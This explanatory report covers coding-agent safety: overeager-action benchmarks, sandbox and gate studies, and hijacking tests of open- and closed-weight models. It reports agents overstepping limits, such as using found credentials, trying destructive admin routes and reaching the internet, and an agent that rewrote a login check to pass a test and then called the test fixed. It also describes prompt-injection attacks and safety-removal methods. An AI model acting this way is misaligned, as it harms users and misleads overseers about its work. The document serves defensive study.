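The setup of OpenHands may better explain why the change in scoring affected it so much more than the other harnesses. In the second study, OpenHands ran commands directly in the test container instead of in its usual Docker environment, and it stopped after 25 steps. If this local setup or an unfinished task left helper files in the workspace, the new scoring rule would have flagged the run. This is a guess, because Qu and colleagues do not give a trap-only rate for each harness, and the first paper does not report these settings.

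Results for the other harnesses are not exactly comparable between the two studies either, because the second study used an older version of Codex CLI, different versions of GLM and MiniMax, and each harness's default extra models for minor jobs. Neither 1.1% nor 42.8% can be taken as a fixed property of OpenHands with Sonnet 4.6.

### Open-weight and closed-weight averages

The table in *SNARE* allows a rough comparison of open-weight and closed-weight models, though the paper does not make one. GLM-5 and MiniMax-M2 are open-weight, and the other three are closed-weight. The figures below are averages of the published rates, with each model counted equally.

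| Harness | Two open-weight models | Three closed-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 15.6% | 13.9% |
| Codex CLI | 18.5% | 14.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.9% | 11.4% |
| OpenHands | 45.1% | 30.2% |
| All four | 22.5% | 17.5% |
| All except OpenHands | 15.0% | 13.3% |

Excluding OpenHands, whose rates are the hardest to interpret, shrinks the five-point gap between open-weight and closed-weight models to less than two points. The remaining gap depends on GPT-5.3-Codex, which has the lowest rate in every harness. Without it, the other two closed-weight models average 17.1% outside OpenHands, higher than the average for the two open-weight models.

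Comparing five models from five developers cannot show whether publishing a model's parameters makes it more or less overeager, since the models also differ in age, size and training. Many of them also ran in a harness that another company had built. When the model and harness used different message formats, a translation program passed requests between them and turned the model's reasoning into plain text, which may have affected some combinations more than others.

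### What a sandbox would have caught

Neither study tests a sandbox, and the researchers in the first ran Codex CLI with full access. The containers protected the researchers' computers and gave every run a fresh start, but they imposed no policy designed to stop the actions being counted. The rates measure how often the models did things that a sandbox would have to contain. The developers have since released successors to these models.

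A sandbox would contain some actions better than others. In one run from the first study, a user asked Claude Code with GLM-4.6 to deploy a service for testing. The agent searched the shell history for a database password, copied it into a settings file and ran the deployment. A sandbox rule that hid the history file would have stopped this.

In another run, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 had to fix a failing test. It rewrote the project's login check to let everyone through, then reported the test as fixed. This was an ordinary edit to a project file, so a file policy that allowed the task would also have allowed the damage. The same is true of the main example in the follow-up study, where agents copied live database credentials from one file in the workspace into a new script in the same workspace. Two models with the same overeager rate could therefore cause very different amounts of harm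 inside the same sandbox.

When Rashidi surveyed 39 papers on execution security, no published test had filled this gap. None of the access-control systems in the survey had been tested against overeager actions, and none of the papers had compared isolation with access control on the same tests.

### Separating safety from incompetence

*V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) is newer and covers more combinations, but it studies attacks instead of harmless requests. It tested 51 combinations of 11 models and five harnesses in 86,496 trials. Some of its 212 risky tasks contain a harmful request from the user. In others, the harmful instruction is in something the agent reads, such as a project file.

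Models are hard to compare on such tasks because a model can avoid harm by being unable to do the work. For example, if a malicious package sends out credentials when installed, an agent that fails to install it leaks nothing, but this doesn't show that the agent was cautious. The benchmark therefore pairs each risky task with a harmless one that needs the same skills, and scores an agent's safety on the risky task only if it passes the harmless one. It detects harm from evidence such as the receiving server's log, since the agent's own record may show only a normal installation.

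Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code passed 92.0% of the twins but caused harm on 20.9% of the risky tasks that counted. Feng and colleagues also found that combinations of model and harness with similar skill could differ widely in safety. The choice of harness mattered more for stronger models, while weaker ones were vulnerable in every harness. These results support testing a model in the harness it will run in, because neither its coding score nor its safety record in another harness reliably predicts how safe it will be there.

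The researchers tried candidate tasks on a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, and normally kept a task only if the model caused the harm and could also complete the twin. This selects for tasks with effective traps, so the percentages are not estimates for everyday work.

### A gate that blocked every listed request

In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) compared an enforced limit on agents with a rules file, a page of written instructions in the project folder. In October 2026, he tested Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, Codex CLI with gpt-6.1-sol, and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model whose exact version the harness did not record.

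The agents worked in a container that could reach only their model provider and a simulated online service. Dhuri turned off permission prompts and Codex's own sandbox. He then put a gate between the agents and the service. This was a filter with a fixed list of forbidden requests and no model involved in its decisions. It handled a request as follows:

1. The agent sends a request to the service, and the gate compares its address and method with the list.
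2. If the request is not on the list, the gate passes it on unchanged.
3. If it is on the list, the gate returns an error and records the attempt. The service never receives the request.

The tests used three kinds of temptation. In the first, the approved route to a service rejected the request, while an old route marked as not for use would have worked. In the second, the agent had access to an administrator's route that could destroy data. In the third, the project or the service contained text instructing the agent to send its access token to another address.

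Agents tried a forbidden request in five of the 90 steps behind the gate. OpenCode with DeepSeek accounted for all five, sending 11 such requests, and the gate blocked them all. In one run, the agent tried the destructive route seven times, once with an administrator's token that it had found in a backup file. Claude Code and Codex CLI made no forbidden requests in 30 steps each, but that is too few steps to rule out a true rate of nearly 10% for either.

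The gate blocked only what Dhuri had listed. In the five tests of the destructive route without a rules file, OpenCode used an access token that it had found in the project and did not need for its task. Those requests reached the service because Dhuri had listed the destructive route but not the use of that token. In five runs with a rules file that forbade using other credentials, no such token reached the service. The agent tried to use one once, but the gate blocked the request because it used the destructive route.

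A mistake in Dhuri's script limits what the study can show about the gate's effect. Every run with the rules file or with no file had the gate, but no run with a neutral file of similar length did. Seven of the 45 runs without the gate sent a request of the forbidden kind to the service, which refused three of them itself. Six of the seven were by OpenCode with DeepSeek and one was by Codex CLI, so Codex CLI's clean record behind the gate does not mean that it never attempts such requests. Because no condition ran both with and without the gate, the study cannot show how many successful requests the gate prevented.

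The rules file had less consistent effects than the gate. On a separate set of coding tasks, it cut Codex CLI's score on hidden tests from 99.0% to 67.7%, while the scores of Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenCode changed by less than 2.5 points. One rule required a unique code on certain requests so that a server could recognise repeats. Codex CLI applied this rule to parts of the program that the task had not mentioned, and the hidden tests then failed. The other agents applied it more narrowly.

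### Why one pairing cannot separate the model from the harness

DeepSeek's model made more attempts to test boundaries than the other two, but it ran only in OpenCode, which ran no other model. Dhuri therefore does not conclude that the model itself is more likely to test boundaries. The extra attempts could come from the model, from OpenCode's instructions and tools, or from the way the two work together.

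The rates from Qu and colleagues show how large the ambiguity can be. Imagine a study that tested only Claude Code with GPT-5.3-Codex, at 5.4%, and OpenHands with GLM-5, at 57.2%. Its readers would see a difference of 51.8 points and no way to divide it. The full table offers two routes between those combinations:

| Order of changes | Effect of changing the model | Effect of changing the harness |
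|---|---|---|
| Model first, then harness | 2.6 points | 49.2 points |
| Harness first, then model | 34.6 points | 17.2 points |

The same change of model adds 2.6 points in Claude Code and 34.6 in OpenHands. Testing DeepSeek in Claude Code and another model in OpenCode would therefore help locate the cause of the attempts, though they might occur only when DeepSeek runs in OpenCode. A team that replaces either the model or the harness needs to measure how the new pair behaves, even if the sandbox stays the same.

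## What differs between open-weight and closed-weight models

Some safeguards are part of the service that runs the model, so a team that switches an agent from a closed-weight model to an open-weight one can lose them even if it keeps the same sandbox. Which ones it loses depends on who runs the new model. Developers of closed-weight models usually offer them through their own services, while an open-weight model can run on the user's own machine or on the servers of a hosting company that had no part in making it.

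### Who controls what in each arrangement

| | Closed-weight model from its developer | Open-weight model from a third-party host | Open-weight model on the user's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor requests | Developer and user | Host and user | User |
| Filter outputs | Developer and user | Host and user | User |
| Withdraw access | Developer | Host, but only from its own service | Nobody, once the user has a copy |
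| Change the model | Developer | Host | User |
| Enforce the sandbox | Whoever runs the commands | Whoever runs the commands | Whoever runs the commands |

Users can monitor and filter in all three arrangements because the harness can log and check whatever passes through it. A developer that runs its own service can also monitor use across many customers, as Anthropic does when its safety systems flag Claude Code sessions. If a third party hosts the model, the model's developer normally sees none of the requests, and the host decides whether to look for misuse.

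The developer of a closed-weight model can close a customer's account or retire the model for everyone. A company that hosts an open-weight model can do either only on its own servers, and a customer can run the same weights elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

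Whoever runs a model can also change what its name refers to. For example, Anthropic's safety system redirected some requests for Claude Fable 5 to an older model. Hosts of open-weight models can make less visible changes, such as quantisation, which stores the parameters with fewer bits to save memory. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested this open-weight model with 8-bit parameters instead of 16-bit ones because its Chinese developer, Z.ai, seems to serve the 8-bit version. In CAISI's tests, the model matched Z.ai's published scores on a science test and a mathematics test, but this is weak evidence about its resistance to attacks. CAISI ran the model on its own servers and warns that Z.ai's service or another host might give different results, especially for security.

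A copy of an open-weight model on the user's machine stays the same until the user replaces it. Similarly, Anthropic says that a user can read the code of a locally installed tool and pin its version, while a remote tool can change after the user has approved it.

The type of model makes no difference in the last row of the table. OpenAI enforces the sandbox in Codex cloud, where commands run on its servers, and a company hosting open-weight models could do the same.

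### The connection that a remote model needs

A harness has to contact a remote model every time it wants the next action. A local model can run with the computer disconnected. How much this matters for the sandbox depends on where the harness runs:

| | Remote model | Local model |
|---|---|---|
| Harness inside the sandbox | The sandbox must allow the provider's address | The sandbox must allow the local model server, unless that is inside too |
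| Harness outside, commands inside | The sandbox needs no connection to the model | The sandbox needs no connection to the model |

When the harness runs inside the sandbox, a remote model always requires a network connection that can also carry data out. In the Cowork case, the attacker sent files out through the address of Anthropic's own models. A local model removes that route, but a sandbox that blocks connections to the user's own machine, as Docker's default policy does, needs an exception for the model server.

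If the harness runs outside the sandbox, sandboxed commands can run without network access even when the model is remote, because the harness makes the connection to the model. This removes most of the advantage a local model has for limiting what commands can contact.

Sandboxing does not remove the difference in privacy between remote and local models, because a remote model still receives the files and command output it works on. If a command prints a password, the agent sends the password to the provider with the next prompt. With a local model, the password stays on the machine unless something else sends it out.

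Many coding tasks involve downloads, so they need network access even when the model runs offline. A developer with a local model may need the same package servers on the allowlist as a developer with a remote one.

Open weights do not by themselves keep an agent offline. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) reported in August 2026 that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had reached the public internet during a test by the start-up Frontier Security. A dispute followed over whether the model's behaviour or the test environment's configuration was to blame. In either case, the model could have used an open connection, and a sandbox with no outside route would have made the question much less important.

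### Which protections travel with the model

CAISI distinguishes two kinds of safeguard. Model-level safeguards are tendencies trained into the weights, such as refusing to help with a crime. System-level safeguards are programs around the model, such as classifiers that check requests and outputs. A sandbox is a third layer, which limits what the agent's commands can do.

If a user downloads an open-weight model, its model-level safeguards come with it, but the developer's system-level safeguards stay on the developer's servers. A third-party host may add its own, but the model can run without them. The sandbox's limits still apply if the user's harness or container enforces them.

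Account controls and many classifiers are meant to protect other people from the user, while a sandbox on a developer's laptop protects the developer from the agent. The sandbox can't replace those safeguards, because someone who wants to use a local model for an attack can turn off the sandbox on their own computer.

For a developer with harmless intentions, losing those misuse controls matters less than losing the filters that detect prompt injection and the models that review the agent's actions. Users can replace some of these protections themselves. Anthropic inspects the results of some tool calls before Claude reads them, and says that a small, fast model can do this. The same check could run beside a local coding model, but the user would have to choose it, test it and keep it up to date as attacks change.

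This check also has to happen while the agent is running. Anthropic notes that if a malicious tool result causes an agent to send data out, the log may show only a successful, authorised request. Any user of a local model can read the logs later, but that would not reliably reveal such an attack.

### When someone changes the weights

Anyone with an open-weight model's weights can also remove its safety training, either by training the model further or by editing the weights directly. CAISI mentions abliteration, a technique that suppresses the internal patterns associated with refusing. For this reason, CAISI treats its measurements of how easily people can misuse a model through prompts as a lower bound on how easily they can misuse it with access to the weights.

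For the owner of a coding agent, a more likely problem is installing a version that someone else has altered. Its description may mention speed or coding ability but not that the changes made it less cautious. Further training can also make a model safer or better suited to one project, and AISI counts such tailoring among the benefits of open weights. In either case, safety results for the original model may no longer apply. CAISI did not test models with their safeguards removed, so its results apply only to the versions that developers released.

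The sandbox enforces the same limits on an altered model as on any other, but an altered model may attempt more forbidden actions and make more use of whatever the sandbox permits.

Sandboxes also need to be stronger as open-weight models become more capable. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) reported that Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run code of its choice in 41 tasks that involved writing exploits for flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The strongest models succeeded in an average of 20. By November, Moonshot had released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI found comparable to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks.

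Neither of these evaluations measured sandbox escapes, but breaking into a simulated network requires some of the same skills. Developers can no longer assume that an open-weight model is too weak to exploit an unpatched kernel. AISI estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed-weight models on offensive security tasks, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

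### CAISI's hijacking tests

CAISI has run the main government tests of whether attackers can take over agents built on open-weight models. It calls this agent hijacking, meaning prompt injection through material the agent reads while working for someone else.

In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models, R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. Across the whole evaluation, CAISI compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Agents using R1-0528, which CAISI considered DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as agents using US frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and sent login details to the attacker.

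This comparison is between DeepSeek and US developers, so it cannot isolate the effect of publishing weights, particularly since gpt-oss is itself open-weight. The ratio also doesn't show the absolute risk, since a rise from 1% to 12% and a rise from 5% to 60% are both twelvefold.

If attacks on two coding agents were equally frequent and equally damaging, but one agent was 12 times as likely to obey them, the expected-harm formula would give that agent 12 times the expected harm. A sandbox would have to cut the damage from a successful attack by about 92% to close that gap. However, the more resistant agent could run in the same sandbox, and the twelvefold gap would remain.

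The July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 is newer and shows a different picture. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with two other open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, and with closed-weight models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The main test works as follows:

1. The agent gets tools and a simulated workspace of synthetic emails, calendar entries and documents.
2. CAISI inserts malicious instructions into one of these three kinds of material. There are four malicious tasks, which gives 12 combinations of task and location.
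3. For each model and combination, CAISI tries 31 publicly available attacks on practice scenarios and selects the most successful.
4. CAISI runs the selected attack on separate test scenarios and checks whether the agent carries out the malicious task.

None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system that repeatedly generated new attacks for each model. This second test covered only one malicious task in one location, with five independent runs. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed-weight US models.

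The two tests are good evidence that open-weight models differ widely and that DeepSeek's 2025 results don't apply to all of them. They are weaker evidence about how much of the remaining gap with closed-weight models comes from the models themselves. CAISI tested the closed-weight models with their developers' system-level safeguards on and the open-weight models with none added. That is a fair comparison for someone choosing between a commercial service and an unprotected local model, but some of the gap may come from the safeguards. A host that adds good safeguards to GLM-5.2 could get a better result.

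These figures are also hard to apply directly to coding agents, because the tasks involved office data and CAISI used a general-purpose harness from the testing framework Inspect. Qu and colleagues found that the same model's rate of overeager actions could change greatly between harnesses, and its resistance to hijacking may vary too.

Kimi has been tested less for hijacking than DeepSeek. CAISI's November 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking covered capability, censorship and adoption, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 covered only offensive skills. CAISI's most recent hijacking result for Kimi is therefore the one for Kimi K2.6 in the GLM-5.2 assessment. CAISI's separate evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered capability and cost.

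CAISI did not report testing whether a sandbox reduced the harm in any of these evaluations. A sandbox would probably have helped more with some of the malicious tasks in the DeepSeek evaluation than with others. A network allowlist could have stopped an agent from downloading malware from an unfamiliar server, and limits on file access could have hidden login details. Neither would have stopped the agent from sending a phishing email through a mail tool it needed for its work.

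### Closed-weight models fail too

Closed weights and a provider's filters make attacks less likely to succeed but don't stop them all, as Anthropic's exercise with the emailed prompt showed. Anthropic also reports that in Gray Swan's test, the success rate against Claude Opus 4.7 rose from about 0.1% on single attempts to 5% or 6% after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses.

In an early test, CAISI found that an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, but attacks CAISI designed specifically for the new version succeeded far more often. Similarly, GLM-5.2's perfect result against public attacks may not hold against attacks designed for it.

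Gray Swan also held a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models, some of them working as coding agents. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, participants found at least one successful attack on every model. The number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, and more capable models were not consistently more resistant.

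Attacks developed against resistant models often worked on less resistant ones. A common worry about open weights is that attackers can practise on their own copy with no provider watching. Such practice is most useful against agents that run the same model. Because attacks rarely transferred to more resistant models, it may be less useful against a better-defended closed-weight model, although the competition does not rule out that it would help.

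A provider's safeguards can also make a failure worse. Claude Code's auto mode allowed malware to start in an attack by Johann Rehberger. Claude sometimes noticed the malware and tried to stop it, but Willison quotes Rehberger's finding that, in a few runs, auto mode blocked the command that would have stopped it.

Users cannot examine a provider's classifiers to find out how often this might happen. They can test the service from outside, but the provider may change it before the next session. Anthropic has published the source code of Claude Code's sandbox, so anyone can inspect that part of the protection. Users cannot tell how an open-weight model will behave by reading its parameters, but they can test the exact copy that will do the work and know that nobody has changed it since.

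### Safer experiments with local models

In November 2026, Willison announced an external-sandbox project with Prime Radiant that is partly meant to make local models safer to try. In the simplest version, two commands download a small Linux system and open a sandbox for the current project. An optional network proxy has a control page that shows its recent activity and lets the user edit the policy while the sandbox is running.

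Willison prefers to enforce limits outside the agent, partly because simpler rules have failed. In March 2026, he discussed an attack on Snowflake's Cortex agent, which ran a command from a malicious README file without asking the user. The agent had a list of commands it treated as safe, but it did not detect another command nested inside one of them. Snowflake fixed the flaw. Willison doesn't trust such lists and prefers to assume that a command may do anything its process is permitted to do.

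Users of his project still have to redirect the harness's tools to the sandbox, choose the folders and hosts that commands can reach, and decide whether to use the proxy. The sandbox does not add the review and filtering that a commercial model service might provide.

O'Shei (2026), in *External sandboxes split agent reasoning from execution*, expects network settings to cause the most trouble. Many projects depend on local databases and internal services, so their tests fail in a minimal sandbox. Developers may then add exceptions until little isolation remains, and the control page makes unwise exceptions as easy to add as necessary ones.

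O'Shei also says the pattern keeps source code off other companies' servers. This is true of running the commands, but a harness that uses a remote model still sends code to the model's provider.

The harness remains on the host, so users have to secure it separately. Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let code in an untrusted project run before Claude Code asked whether the user trusted the folder. In the simplest case, Claude Code read the project's settings at startup and automatically ran a command that an attacker had put there. An external sandbox that received only the model's commands would not have contained this command, because the harness ran it itself. Anthropic fixed this by having Claude Code wait for the user's approval before processing the project's settings.
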